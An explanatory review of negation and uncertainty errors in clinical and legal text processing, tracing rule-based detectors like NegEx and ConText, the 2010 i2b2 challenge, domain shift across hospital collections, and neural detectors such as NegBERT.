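# Negation errors in clinical and legal language models

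## What a negation error is

A negation error is a mistake about what a text denies, doubts or exempts. A computer program makes one when it reads "no fracture" as a fracture, records a suspected illness as a diagnosed one, or applies a legal rule without the "unless" clause that changes the result. Language models, which learn to interpret and produce language from large amounts of text, make these errors, as did earlier, simpler text-processing software. Researchers have measured the problem in medicine since 2001, but far less in law.

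A dissection is a tear in the wall of an artery, and one in the aorta, the body's main artery, can kill within hours. A radiologist who looks for a dissection on a scan and finds none writes "no evidence of dissection". *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection* (Weng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that "dissection" is on a list of terms at Chi Mei Hospital in Taiwan that trigger highlighting in the report or a message to a pager. Software that only matches the word raises the same alarm whether or not the patient has a tear. In *Deep Learning Approach for Negation and Speculation Detection*, Weng, Liu and Chen (2023) counted 673 uses of "dissection" in 6,000 reports from the hospital's three branches. In 147 of them, the radiologist was denying the finding or speculating in a way that had nothing to do with an abnormality.

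A contract clause may state a ban and then limit it with an exception. *ContractNLI* (Koreeda and Manning, 2021), a study of non-disclosure agreements (contracts that oblige a party to keep information secret), quotes a clause that bars the recipient from disclosing confidential information to any person or entity, "except its employees or partners". A program that misses the exception will wrongly report that the recipient may not share the information with its own employees.

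### Cues, scope and assertion status

A *negation cue* is a word or sign that denies something, such as "no", "without", "denies", or the "(-)" that some radiologists put beside the name of a disease. The *scope* of a cue is the part of the text it applies to. *A context-blocks model for identifying clinical relationships in patient records* includes a hospital-record sentence that begins "He denied ever having any chest pain, chest pressure, shortness of breath", continues with "dyspnea on exertion" (breathlessness during effort), and ends with the patient's discharge. The cue is "denied", and its scope covers the symptoms but not the discharge.

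*Assertion status* is how a text presents a finding, such as present or absent. In *Determining Assertion Status for Medical Problems in Clinical Records*, Clark, Aberdeen and colleagues used six statuses from the 2010 i2b2/VA challenge, a contest in which research teams ran their software on the same hospital records. The table gives a phrase from a real note for each status.

| Status | Words in the record | Finding |
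|---|---|---|
| Present | "multiple liver metastases" | The patient has it |
| Absent | "He denied ever having any chest pain" | The patient does not have it |
| Possible | "question of pulmonary nodules in the chest" | The doctor is unsure |
| Conditional | "irritable with palpation of the scalp" | It occurs only in certain circumstances |
| Hypothetical | "if the patient is symptomatic" | It may arise later |
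| Someone else's | "Her brother had developed the typical rash" | A relative has it |

A finding can fit more than one status. In the sentence about the man who went home, annotators marked chest pain, chest pressure and shortness of breath as absent. He had also denied "dyspnea", but they marked it as conditional because of the words "on exertion". Projects also differ in what they count as absent. *Negation's Not Solved* (Wu, Miller and colleagues, 2014) compared four collections of labelled medical text and found that "afebrile" (without fever) counted as an absent finding in the 2010 contest but not in the other three, whose rules required a separate negation word. *Geriatric syndromes extraction from discharge summaries* (Guellil, Andres and colleagues, 2026) applied a more recent scheme, with separate marks for negated, suspected, historical and low-confidence mentions, to 2,040 Scottish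 hospital summaries.

An *uncertainty cue* marks a finding as doubtful. *The BioScope corpus* (Vincze, Szarvas and colleagues, 2008), in which linguists marked every cue and its scope, gives the example "A small amount of adenopathy [enlarged lymph nodes] cannot be completely excluded". "Cannot" is a negation cue in other sentences, but here it combines with "excluded" to express doubt, and the scope is the whole sentence. A program that only looks for negative words will wrongly report that the patient has no adenopathy.

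Scope errors also occur with uncertainty cues. The "question of" in the table comes from a longer list of scan findings, in which the doctor was unsure about the lung nodules but stated the liver metastases as fact. Clark and colleagues' software extended the scope of "question of" to the metastases and labelled them as possible.

### Why denials and exceptions are so common

Doctors record what they did not find, such as "no wheezing," because an absence narrows the diagnosis. If the note doesn't mention wheezing, the next doctor cannot tell whether anyone listened to the patient's chest. Weng, Liu and Chen mention that radiologists also want protection against later lawsuits, so a report on a normal scan may warn that the method can miss small lesions, and thus name a disease that nobody suspects.

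Clinical notes contain many negated statements. In *A controlled trial of automated classification of negation from clinical notes*, Elkin, Brown and colleagues (2005) identified 1,823 negative concepts among the 14,792 in 41 outpatient evaluations from Johns Hopkins, about 44 per note. Vincze and colleagues found negation in 13.6% of the sentences in their radiology reports and uncertainty in 13.4%. In *Negation and uncertainty detection in clinical texts written in Spanish*, Solarte Pabón, Montenegro and colleagues (2022) reported 25.5% for negation and 7.5% for uncertainty in a collection of Spanish clinical text. The share varies widely with the kind of document, and the proportion of labelled findings that were negated ranged from 4% to 21% across Wu and colleagues' four collections.

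Drafters put exceptions into legal rules by design. The *quick guide* from the House Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers draft bills for the US House of Representatives, describes the usual order of a provision. A general rule states the main message, exceptions then identify the persons or things it doesn't cover, and special rules follow. This order makes the main point easy to find, but it also means that a statute's opening sentence can be correct for most people and wrong for the person asking. Contracts follow a similar pattern, and Koreeda and Manning note that an exception can appear pages away from the rule it modifies.

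### The kinds of error

A *reversal* turns a denied fact into an asserted one, or the other way round. Clark and colleagues' software, which combined hand-written patterns with machine learning, labelled 264 of 3,609 absent problems as present, and 121 problems that were present as absent. They found that in 156 of the 264 cases the software had detected a negation, but its final step gave that evidence too little weight. In about half of the 121, it had applied a negation beyond the clause or phrase where it belonged.

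In the remaining 108 of the 264 cases, the software found no cue at all. This is a *dropped cue*, and a small typing error can cause it. *An Extraction Tool for Venous Thromboembolism Symptom Identification in Primary Care Notes* describes a tool that searches for symptoms of blood clots and reports that it missed the negation of symptoms that followed a misspelled "denies". NegEx, a widely used rule-based detector from 2001, overlooked the "No" in "1.No evidence of tumor" because there was no space after the full stop. Software that writes text can also drop a cue, by leaving the "no" out of a summary.

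An *unsupported denial* is a statement that something is absent when nobody asked about it or checked for it. For example, a program might draft "denies chest pain" after a consultation in which chest pain never came up. Even if the statement is true, a later doctor may take it as evidence that someone checked and rule out a diagnosis because of it.

Software can also turn uncertainty into certainty. The 2010 records gave 883 problems as possible, and Clark and colleagues' system labelled 383 of them as present. Similar confusions led to errors in a later computer search of medical records for heart disease and stroke. *A rule-based electronic phenotyping algorithm for detecting clinically relevant cardiovascular disease cases* lists 66 patients whom the search wrongly counted as cases. For 43 of them, a doctor had suspected the disease, for example a heart attack, but later rejected the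 diagnosis.

A *missed exception* occurs when a model applies or reports a legal rule without the "unless" or "except" clause that changes its result. That clause may have its own exception, called a *nested exception*. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tests language models on an invented statute about spacecraft crews that includes a nested exception. Under the statute, a crew member needs 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt, unless the mission is orbital. A model that stops after the age exemption will wrongly clear an unlicensed 60-year-old for an orbital mission.

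### Systems that extract, write and recommend

The effect of a negation error depends on what the software does. An extraction system turns text into entries, such as a diagnosis code, an alert, or a row in a table of contract terms. A negation error makes the entry wrong but leaves the original text intact, so anyone who goes back to the text can see the mistake. Until someone does, the entry is treated as correct. Vincze and colleagues point out that a hospital may face a financial penalty for over-coding if it bills for a disease its doctors only suspected or ruled out. A researcher studying heart disease may also include patients who never had it.

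Systems that write produce text that later readers treat as the record. They include AI scribes, which record a consultation and draft the clinical note from it, and tools that summarise contracts. Whoever signs the draft has to check it. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (2025) describes an audit of 50 drafts, one of which recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Of the six doctors who worked from that draft, five removed the false statement and the least experienced left it in. An unsupported denial is probably harder to spot than an invented event like this, because "no chest pain" looks like every other line in the note.

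Decision support gives a clinician or an official an alert, recommendation or determination about a case, but that person may never see the sentence where an error occurred. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* (2026), a paper on acute stroke, describes a case in which the model picked out the relevant patient details but added invented content and reached the wrong recommendation. That was not a negation error, but misreading a negation could do the same damage. Doctors avoid clot-dissolving drugs in patients with an aortic dissection, so a program that misread "no evidence of dissection" as a dissection could advise against a drug the patient needs. Similarly, in a legal case, an official may see only "not eligible" and not the sentence where the error occurred.

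A single large language model can pull the facts from a file, summarise them and recommend a decision in one answer. An error in the facts then carries through to the recommendation.

### Precision, recall and F1

Researchers usually report a detector's accuracy with three numbers. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are correct, *recall* is the share of the items the software should flag that it does flag, and the *F1 score* is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either one is low. For example, Clark and colleagues' software labelled 3,321 absent problems correctly, missed 288, and wrongly labelled 157 other problems absent.

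- Precision = 3,321 / (3,321 + 157) = 0.955
- Recall = 3,321 / (3,321 + 288) = 0.920
- F1 = 2 × 0.955 × 0.920 / (0.955 + 0.920) = 0.937

The system with an F1 of 0.937 still made 445 errors on its 477 test notes, nearly one per note. It missed 288 absences and reported 157 false ones. With the same results, a hospital producing 1,000 such notes a day would record about 550 absent problems as present every day, and about 250 present problems as absent. Errors add up because each note contains many findings. Elkin and colleagues' system had a recall of 97.2% but made 209 errors in 41 notes, about five in each, because each note held about 360 concepts.

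Detectors are better now. In Weng and colleagues' 2026 comparison, the best model reached an F1 of 0.985 after training on thousands of labelled radiology reports. GPT-5.3 Chat, a general-purpose model given only ten examples, reached 0.974. The test covered twelve alert words in 1,200 reports, where those words appeared 1,160 times in denials or irrelevant speculation. The two scores imply roughly 35 and 60 errors, or about 30 to 50 a day in a hospital that writes 1,000 such reports daily.

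Scores also depend on what researchers count. Weng, Liu and Chen measured how well a keyword search that ignored negation found the genuine findings. It found all of them because it returned every keyword, and its F1 was 0.859 even though a quarter of what it returned was false. An overall score can similarly hide a weak category. Clark and colleagues' software scored 0.934 across all six statuses but 0.630 on possible problems, which made up fewer than 5% of the total.

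F1 also gives both kinds of error equal weight. When software marks an absent dissection as present, a doctor opens a report unnecessarily, but when it marks a real dissection as absent, no alert goes out.

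## Rule-based detectors and the dispute over whether negation was solved, 2001 to 2014

Around 2000, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh were selecting patients for studies with a program that searched hospital records for diseases and symptoms. After a word such as "no" or "denies", the program labelled every finding in the rest of the sentence as absent. In "The chest X-ray showed no infiltrates and EKG revealed sinus tachycardia", this rule would wrongly mark tachycardia (a fast heartbeat) as absent. *A Simple Algorithm for Identifying Negated Findings and Diseases in Discharge Summaries* (Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues, 2001) described the program's replacement, NegEx. Much of the next decade's work on medical negation either extended NegEx's short list of rules or competed with it.

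### How NegEx works

NegEx takes one sentence at a time and labels each finding in it as absent or not absent.

1. A separate program finds the diseases and symptoms. It strips out the punctuation, compares the sentence with terms from the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a large catalogue of medical vocabulary, and replaces each match with a code. It prefers the longest match, so "nonspecific viral rash" becomes one finding and not just "rash".
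2. NegEx looks for negation cues, which its developers call trigger phrases. Twenty-three of them, such as "no", "denies", "without" and "no evidence of", deny a finding that comes after them. Two, "unlikely" and "declined", deny a finding that comes before them.
3. It discards pseudo-triggers. These ten phrases contain a negative word but don't deny the finding: "gram negative" describes a type of bacterium, and "not certain if" expresses doubt.
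4. It sets the scope. A finding counts as absent if no more than five words separate it from the trigger.

Chapman and colleagues give the example "The patient denied experiencing chest pain on exertion". The indexing program turns "chest pain" into a code. NegEx correctly labels the chest pain absent because "denied" is a trigger, the sentence contains no pseudo-trigger, and only "experiencing" stands between "denied" and the code.

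"No change of tumor" looks like a negated finding, but it describes a tumour that is still there. If the index includes "tumor", NegEx finds the trigger "no", counts two words between it and the finding, and labels the tumour absent. A pseudo-trigger "no change" would prevent this, but the 2001 list doesn't have one. *Evaluation of Negation Phrases in Narrative Clinical Reports* (2001), a companion study, added it with the example "There has been no change in the patient's jaw disease". The new entry covers only that wording, so "no significant change" needs another.

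### The 2001 results

Chapman and colleagues tested NegEx on 1,000 sentences from the discharge summaries of two intensive care units. Half contained a trigger phrase or a similar expression, and half contained no trigger. Three doctors labelled 728 of the 1,235 findings in these sentences as present, 343 as absent and 164 as ambiguous. The researchers combined "present" and "ambiguous" into "not absent" because NegEx has no label for ambiguous findings.

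Medical researchers usually call recall *sensitivity*. They often also report *specificity*, the share of non-absent findings that the program correctly did not mark as absent.

| Measure | NegEx, all 1,000 sentences | NegEx, the 500 trigger sentences | Earlier program, all 1,000 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall (sensitivity) | 77.8% | 82.4% | 88.3% |
| Specificity | 94.5% | 82.5% | 85.3% |
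| Precision | 84.5% | 84.5% | 68.4% |

NegEx labelled 316 findings absent, 267 correctly and 49 wrongly, and missed 76 absent findings, giving an F1 of 0.81. The earlier program found 19 more of the absent findings but wrongly labelled about 130 findings absent.

Later papers report these results differently. *Negation detection in Swedish clinical text* (Skeppstedt, 2011) gives NegEx's recall as 82.4%, which covers only the sentences with a trigger. *Automation of a Problem List Using Natural Language Processing* (Meystre and Haug, 2005) gives a sensitivity of 94.5% and a specificity of 77.8%, which swaps the two figures. The original comparison also treats the two programs differently, because the earlier program's recall of 88.3% leaves out 19 absent findings in sentences without a trigger, while NegEx's 77.8% counts them as misses. Counting them for both programs lowers the earlier one's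 recall to 83.4%, so NegEx's recall was between five and six points lower, rather than about ten.

The high specificity is due in large part to the design of the test. Half the sentences had no trigger, so NegEx could not wrongly mark any finding in them as absent. In the other half, it made this error on about one in six of the findings that were not absent.

The researchers had mistakenly listed "versus" as a negation trigger, which caused 16 of the 49 false denials. In "pneumonia versus bronchitis for her cough", the doctor is undecided and denies neither disease. Without that entry, precision would have been 89%. "Not" was harder to fix, and 10 of the 24 findings marked absent because of it were errors. Chapman and colleagues compare "We did not treat the infection" with "We did not detect an infection". The two sentences have nearly the same grammar, but the patient has an infection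 only in the first, and a program can't tell them apart without knowing that doctors treat infections that exist.

The 76 misses had several causes. Some lists of symptoms ran past the five-word limit. NegEx missed "nephrotic syndrome was ruled out" because it listed "ruled out" only as a phrase that comes before a finding. The researchers had also put "no further" among the pseudo-triggers, but the doctors read "no further bleeding" to mean that the bleeding had stopped.

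The companion study ran NegEx with a longer list of 66 phrases on 42,160 reports of ten types. Seven phrases accounted for 90% of the negations that NegEx found, and "no" alone accounted for about half. Doctors checked 813 findings that the program had labelled absent and agreed with 791 of the labels, a precision of 97%. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier test's 84.5%, because the doctors used a looser definition of absent. They counted a finding as absent if it belonged to the patient's past or might only arise in future, whereas the earlier test had classed such cases as "not absent". The companion study also didn't measure how many negations NegEx missed.

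### Errors that depend on the part of the record

In 2005, Elkin and colleagues built a similar detector with more rules and a list of phrases that stop a negation from applying to the words that follow. In "denied a history of previous cardiac disease other than palpitations", the phrase "other than" ends the scope of "denied", so the detector does not treat the palpitations as negated.

They trace the rules' errors to two causes. The software missed negations inside a single word, such as "nontender" and "colorless", and its rules treated "but not" and "but it never" as double negatives. The reviewer also found 205 negated concepts that had no match in SNOMED CT, the standard list of clinical terms that the software used. The published recall of 97.2% excludes these concepts, and counting them as misses would lower it to about 87%.

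Recall also varied between sections of a note. It was 99.4% in the review of systems, where the doctor runs through symptoms organ by organ, but 64.7% in the part of the assessment that sets out problems and diagnoses. This is probably because doctors list symptoms in a few stock phrases but weigh diagnoses in fuller, less predictable sentences. Skeppstedt cites a similar result for NegEx on pathology reports, where precision ranged from 19% to 84% depending on the section.

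### ConText

A patient may not currently have a disease that their record mentions, even if the record doesn't deny it. The disease may be one they had in the past, one a relative had, or something to watch for. *ConText* (Chapman, Chu and Dowling, 2007) extended NegEx to cover these cases in emergency department reports, as part of software for spotting outbreaks of respiratory illness. A fuller evaluation followed in 2009.

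By default, ConText marks each finding as affirmed by the doctor, recent, and the patient's own. A trigger changes one of these values if the finding falls within the trigger's scope. "If" and "return" make a finding hypothetical, "history" makes it historical, and "father" or "aunt" assigns it to someone else. Each property has its own triggers and pseudo-triggers, which are phrases that contain a trigger but don't change the value. For example, "history of present illness" is a standard heading for the current complaint, so it doesn't make a finding historical.

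ConText also drops the five-word limit. A scope normally runs to the end of the sentence unless a termination term ends it sooner. In "She denies headache but complains of dizziness", the scope of "denies" stops at "but". In "History of COPD, presenting with shortness of breath", "presenting" ends the scope of "history", so ConText marks the chronic lung disease as historical and the shortness of breath as recent. In "Mother has CHF and patient presents with chest pain", the word "patient" stops ConText from attributing the chest pain to the mother.

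The 2007 test used 90 reports in which a doctor had labelled 1,620 findings.

| Property | Value to detect | Findings with that value | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Negated | 773 | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Temporality | Historical (began at least 14 days earlier) | 95 | 67.4% | 74.2% |
| Temporality | Hypothetical | 40 | 82.5% | 94.3% |
| Experiencer | Someone other than the patient | 8 | 50.0% | 100% |

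ConText's negation score is far above the one from 2001, but its task was easier. It covered only 55 conditions, and other software had already converted some words and numbers into negated conditions before ConText processed them. For example, "afebrile" became an absent fever, and a pulse of 75 became an absent tachycardia. The doctor also revised some labels after seeing where they differed from the software's output, though only four of these changes concerned negation.

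ConText made 46 negation errors, half of them missed denials and half false ones. In "has not been on steroids for his asthma", it applied "not" to the asthma because its developers had left out a NegEx rule that would have prevented the error. It also labelled fever absent in "patient does not know if she has a fever", a sentence the developers considered hard even for people to classify. Judging when a condition occurred was harder still, because "history" can refer to years of lung disease or a few days of a blocked nose, and some sentences about old complaints contain no trigger.

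The 2009 evaluation covered six types of report, and citations of its results also vary. Wu and colleagues list a precision of 92% and a recall of 94%, while *ContextD* (Afzal, Pons and colleagues, 2014) lists a precision of 94% and a recall of 92%. The F1 score is 0.93 either way.

### The 2010 i2b2/VA challenge

The US research centre i2b2 and the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) ran the 2010 contest, in which software had to assign one of the six assertion statuses to each medical problem in a note. The training set had 349 notes with 11,967 problems, and the test set had 477 notes with 18,550.

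Kim, Riloff and Meystre (2011), in *Improving Classification of Medical Assertions in Clinical Notes*, report that nearly all the best entries used machine learning. These programs learn from labelled examples how strongly each nearby word, or other feature of the sentence, points to each status, rather than following a fixed list of rules. The best of the 21 teams reached an overall F1 of 0.936. Kim and colleagues came sixth with 0.930, then revised their system to do better on the rare statuses and reached 0.942.

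| Status | Share of test problems | Best contest entry, F1 | Kim and colleagues' revised system, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 70.2% | 0.959 | 0.962 |
| Absent | 19.5% | 0.942 | 0.955 |
| Possible | 4.8% | 0.643 | 0.642 |
| Hypothetical | 3.9% | 0.884 | 0.897 |
| Conditional | 0.9% | 0.263 | 0.443 |
| Someone else's | 0.8% | 0.824 | 0.887 |

The overall scores mostly reflect performance on the two most common statuses. In the contest, Kim and colleagues' software recognised only 22% of the conditional problems and labelled most of the rest as present. Some of the later gain came from a quirk of the labelling rules, which classed allergies as conditional, so the revised system could look for a section heading such as "Medication Allergies".

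The new systems still used the rules. Kim and colleagues ran ConText on every sentence and gave its output to their classifier. With only that output and the section heading, the classifier scored 0.900 overall and 0.866 on absent problems. The features they added for the contest raised the overall score by three points.

### Why uncertainty proved harder than negation

In the table, possible problems score about 30 points lower than absent ones. This is partly because possible problems were rare, and a classifier learns less from fewer examples. But hypothetical problems were rarer still and scored 0.884, and problems of relatives made up under 1% of the total and scored 0.824. Both have telltale words, such as "if" and "mother". Doubt can be expressed with many more words, most of which are also used in sentences that express no doubt.

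The BioScope corpus made it possible to measure this. Vincze and colleagues built it from more than 20,000 sentences in radiology reports, biology papers and biology abstracts. Two linguists marked the sentences independently, and a third settled disagreements. In the radiology reports, the word "or" expressed doubt 98% of the time, as in "viral or reactive airways disease". In the abstracts it did so only 9% of the time. A detector that learned from the radiology reports to treat "or" as a sign of doubt would be wrong about most uses of the word in the abstracts.

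The linguists also agreed less on uncertainty cues than on negation cues. Vincze and colleagues scored one linguist's marks against the other's and found an F1 of 0.91 for negation cues and 0.84 for uncertainty cues in the radiology reports, and 0.91 and 0.79 in the abstracts. In the papers and abstracts, the linguists also agreed less on the scope of uncertainty than on the scope of negation. In the radiology reports, however, they agreed on the full scope of an uncertainty 82% of the time and of a negation 76%.

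Doctors and lay readers also disagree about which findings are ambiguous. In Skeppstedt's study, two doctors and a rater without medical training labelled the same sentences. In 72% of the sentences where the doctors and the lay rater disagreed about whether a finding was negated, one side had marked it as ambiguous.

CoNLL-2010, a conference on computational language learning with a yearly contest, used BioScope for a task on detecting uncertainty cues and their scope. Systems built on the corpus, like the people who labelled it, did better on negation than on uncertainty. Afzal and colleagues describe one that detected negation with a precision of 92% and a recall of 90%, but uncertainty with 85% and 63%. It missed more than a third of the doubtful statements, which a program that only labels doubt would pass on as facts. The gap narrowed but remained when transformers, a later kind of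 neural network, were used. Solarte Pabón and colleagues reached 0.92 for the scope of negation in Spanish notes and 0.80 for uncertainty.

### Wu and colleagues' test of four collections

By 2014 the published scores gave the impression that at least plain negation was a solved problem. Wu and colleagues listed seven detectors with F1 scores between 0.80 and 0.95. Most of these scores came from the records of a single institution, so they could not show how a detector would do elsewhere. Wu and colleagues therefore ran detectors across four collections of labelled text:

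- *SHARP* has radiology reports on narrowed arteries from the Mayo Clinic and breast cancer notes from Group Health in Seattle.
- *i2b2* is the data from the 2010 challenge, mostly discharge summaries.
- *MiPACQ* mixes Mayo notes on colon cancer with medical encyclopedia articles and questions that doctors had asked.
- The *NegEx Test Set* has sentences from 120 Pittsburgh reports of six types, which the developers of ConText had used to evaluate it.

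The study compared an unmodified version of NegEx with a new classifier. For each finding, the classifier used the words up to ten places on either side, any negation cue, and the grammar of the sentence, which can link "no" to the last item in a long list. Both programs received the findings already marked, so every error was about negation. In the table, a classifier tested on its own collection had been trained only on that collection's training part.

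| Detector (F1 score) | SHARP | i2b2 | MiPACQ | NegEx Test Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegEx, unmodified | 0.623 | 0.821 | 0.713 | 0.953 |
| Classifier trained on SHARP | 0.935 | 0.807 | 0.612 | 0.873 |
| Classifier trained on i2b2 | 0.747 | 0.936 | 0.719 | 0.954 |
| Classifier trained on MiPACQ | 0.729 | 0.826 | 0.736 | 0.593 |
| Classifier trained on the NegEx Test Set | 0.586 | 0.811 | 0.706 | – |
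| Classifier trained on the other three | 0.790 | 0.839 | 0.691 | 0.699 |

NegEx did well on reports from the hospital system where its developers had written the rules, and worse everywhere else. The classifier trained on SHARP also scored lower on other collections, falling from 0.935 on SHARP to 0.807 on i2b2 and 0.612 on MiPACQ. This loss of accuracy on unfamiliar text is called *domain shift*. NegEx's lowest score, on SHARP, is somewhat uncertain because that test set had only 48 negated findings, so a few errors could change the score considerably. The i2b2 test set had 3,609, so the drop of 11 to 13 points there for classifiers trained on one other collection is much more reliable.

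Adding training data from other collections did not solve the problem. When Wu and colleagues trained the classifier on growing portions of the i2b2 notes, its scores on SHARP and MiPACQ stopped improving after about a fifth of the notes. Adding the i2b2 notes to SHARP's own training data lowered the score on SHARP from 0.935 to 0.909, while adding MiPACQ raised it slightly. They also tried a technique that lets a classifier learn both general and collection-specific weights, but it did not help consistently, and it also needs labelled local text.

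Differences in vocabulary explain part of the shift. "Denies" was among the more useful words in the other three collections but ranked 1,195th in SHARP, where the only denial was by a patient who denied smoking. Radiologists describe images, not what patients tell them, so a classifier trained on their reports has little chance to learn the word.

Some of the loss comes from the projects' different definitions of a negation. Only the i2b2 rules counted "afebrile" as one, because they were based on what the doctor meant. Among the 3,609 absent problems in i2b2, Wu and colleagues counted 299 whose own wording made them negative, including 124 cases of "afebrile" and others such as "NAD" for "no acute distress". A detector that relied entirely on separate cues would miss all 299, which would limit its F1 on i2b2 to about 0.96 even if it made no other mistakes. That accounts for roughly 4 of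 the 18 points that NegEx lost there, so most of its errors must have another cause.

Both definitions are reasonable. A researcher looking for patients with fever needs "afebrile" to count as a denial, while a linguist studying how cues work has no cue to mark. But a detector built on one definition loses points under the other, even if it applies its own definition correctly to every note. Wu and colleagues also looked at the length and type of the findings, and neither fully explained the differences between collections.

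### Tuning to one hospital or working everywhere

Wu and colleagues distinguished two claims that earlier work had conflated. A method is *optimizable* if its users can get it to score highly on a particular kind of text by editing the rules or training it on labelled local examples. It is *generalizable* if it works on a new kind of text without such changes. Negation detection had repeatedly proved optimizable, and researchers had taken this as evidence that it was generalizable. Wu and colleagues advised hospitals to label some of their own notes or adapt the rules before relying on a detector.

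Wu and colleagues' own results offer a good argument for simple rules. No classifier trained on a single other collection beat unmodified NegEx by a statistically significant margin on any of the four collections. The classifier trained on the other three did beat it on SHARP and i2b2, but scored 0.699 on the NegEx Test Set, where the rules scored 0.953. A hospital with no labelled notes of its own therefore had little reason to prefer a trained classifier. Earlier comparisons were also mixed. Afzal and colleagues cite one in which rules beat classifiers on discharge reports and another in which a classifier beat an extended NegEx, and they see no clear winner.

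Rules are also easy to inspect and repair. Deleting "versus" is quick, and the reason it helps is clear. When Afzal and colleagues adapted ConText to Dutch, they found that family doctors write "fever-" for an absent fever, so they added a rule for the minus sign. They also cut the scope to six words because these doctors' notes are terse. The final program used 41 triggers and scored between 0.87 and 0.93 on negation across four types of document. Identifying historical findings remained difficult, with scores of 0.26 to 0.54.

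That success depended on local work, though. Afzal and colleagues refined their rules on half of a labelled collection, and a Dutch speaker who knew clinical language had to correct the machine-translated triggers. Skeppstedt's Swedish version of NegEx, which was adapted less, kept a recall of 82% on sentences with triggers, but its precision was 75%, against 84.5% for the English original. One trigger, *icke*, means "non-" or "not" and is part of the names of diseases such as *icke allergisk astma* (non-allergic asthma), so the program marked an illness that the patient had as absent. All seven uses of *icke* in the test caused this error.

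The strongest argument for rules is therefore their low cost. Wu and colleagues' evidence counts equally against moving NegEx or a trained classifier to another hospital without checking it there. *Applying Natural Language Processing to Textual Data From Clinical Data Warehouses* (2023), a systematic review, found that researchers still often used rules to detect negation and other context, with F1 scores of about 0.90, and that the rules frequently needed customization. *Clinical concept recognition* (2023) notes that MetaMap, a standard program for finding UMLS terms in text, includes NegEx and lets users add their own rules. A hospital that installs MetaMap still has to find out which of its doctors' phrases are missing from NegEx's list.

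## Neural detectors, image labels and hospital alerts, 2016 to 2023

NegEx and ConText decide what a "no" covers by counting words or looking for a word that ends the negation, such as "but". They don't use the sentence's grammar, so they sometimes mark too few findings as negated and sometimes too many. From 2016, some researchers replaced the rules with neural networks that learn what a negation covers from labelled sentences. Others kept the rules but applied them to a diagram of the sentence's grammar. Researchers later used grammar-based rules to label hundreds of thousands of chest X-rays, and in 2023 a team in Taiwan tested both approaches on false alerts.

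### Labelling every word

NegEx gives each finding one label, while a neural detector labels every word in the sentence, and a finding counts as absent if it falls within the scope of a negation cue. *NegBERT* (Khandelwal and Sawant, 2019) gives the example "This is not a negation", where "not" is the cue and "a negation" is its scope.

In 2016 several groups tried recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time and carry forward a numerical summary of the earlier words. The bidirectional LSTM, a version that reads the sentence in both directions, did best in two comparisons that Khandelwal and Sawant review. Its label for a disease can depend on later words, such as "was ruled out", a phrase that NegEx missed in that position. It needs no handwritten trigger list or word limit, but people must first mark the cues and scopes in many sentences to train it.

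The networks did poorly when they had few negated sentences. On the abstracts in BioScope, the best recurrent network had an F1 of 0.921 for negation scope, and a classifier from 2009 had 0.907. On BioScope's full papers, which have about a fifth as many negated sentences, the network scored 0.777 and the classifier 0.847.

NegBERT needed less labelled text because it started from BERT, a model that Google published in 2018. BERT is a *transformer*, a network that relates every word in a passage to every other word at once. Google had *pretrained* it on a large body of general text, in which it learned to predict missing words. Khandelwal and Sawant then *fine-tuned* it, which means they continued the training on a smaller set of examples labelled for one task. NegBERT works in three steps:

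1. One copy of BERT sorts the words into four classes: words with a negating prefix ("impolite"), single-word cues ("not"), parts of longer cues ("neither" and "nor"), and all other words.
2. The program inserts a marker in front of each cue.
3. Another copy of BERT labels each word of the marked sentence as inside or outside the scope.

The table compares NegBERT's F1 scores with the best earlier ones. None of the four collections contains hospital records.

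| Test text | Cues, best earlier system | Cues, NegBERT | Scope, best earlier system | Scope, NegBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sherlock Holmes stories | 0.923 | 0.929 | 0.894 | 0.924 |
| BioScope abstracts | 0.987 | 0.957 | 0.921 | 0.957 |
| BioScope full papers | 0.978 | 0.924 | 0.847 | 0.912 |
| Product and film reviews | 0.896 | 0.871 | 0.899 | 0.910 |

NegBERT was better than earlier systems at identifying scope, the words a negation cue applies to, in all four collections, but worse at detecting the cues themselves in three of them. The best earlier cue detector on BioScope used a word list taken from BioScope itself, and a list is hard to beat at spotting "no" and "without".

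An earlier analysis had found that scopes in BioScope and the reviews often begin or end at a punctuation mark, so a network could score well by learning to stop at commas. Khandelwal and Sawant therefore scored sentences with and without such boundaries separately. In the abstracts, NegBERT got the entire scope right in 95.8% of the sentences with a punctuation boundary and 95.0% of those without. In the reviews the figures were 90.8% and 54.9%, and they attributed the gap to a shortage of training examples. Domain shift also remained a problem. After training on the abstracts, NegBERT scored 0.174 on cues in the reviews.

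### What pretraining alone did not teach

While fine-tuned BERT was setting records on detecting negation scope, other researchers found that without fine-tuning it largely ignored negation. Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, used sentences from a 1983 experiment on how people's brains respond to words. She compared the probabilities BERT gave to "bird" and "tree" as endings for "A robin is a" and "A robin is not a". The true ending changes when "not" appears, but BERT's preferences showed no general understanding of negation. The test was small, with 72 such sentences and 16 others that varied in how natural they sounded. In the 1983 experiment, people's brain responses within the first 400 milliseconds also favoured "bird" after "not a".

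Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, added a negation to tens of thousands of fill-in-the-blank questions. The larger version of BERT completed both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly". In the largest group of questions, which had about 20,000, adding the negation left the model's top answer unchanged 45% of the time on average. Kassner and Schütze suspect this happens because negated sentences are too rare in the training text. A model that learns by predicting missing words also tends to copy the answer from the most similar sentence in that text, which is usually affirmative.

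Their next experiment helps to explain why NegBERT could work anyway. They trained a new BERT on invented statements of the form "x is good" and "x is not bad". When trained only to predict missing words, it correctly completed about 90% of the statements in its training data but only 20% of new ones. After fine-tuning on statements labelled true or false, it classified every new statement correctly. A model has little reason to treat "can" and "cannot" differently when it is trained only to predict missing words, but it does when the correct label depends on the negation. Scope detection is also easier, because a model can mark which words "cannot" applies to without having learned whether birds fly.

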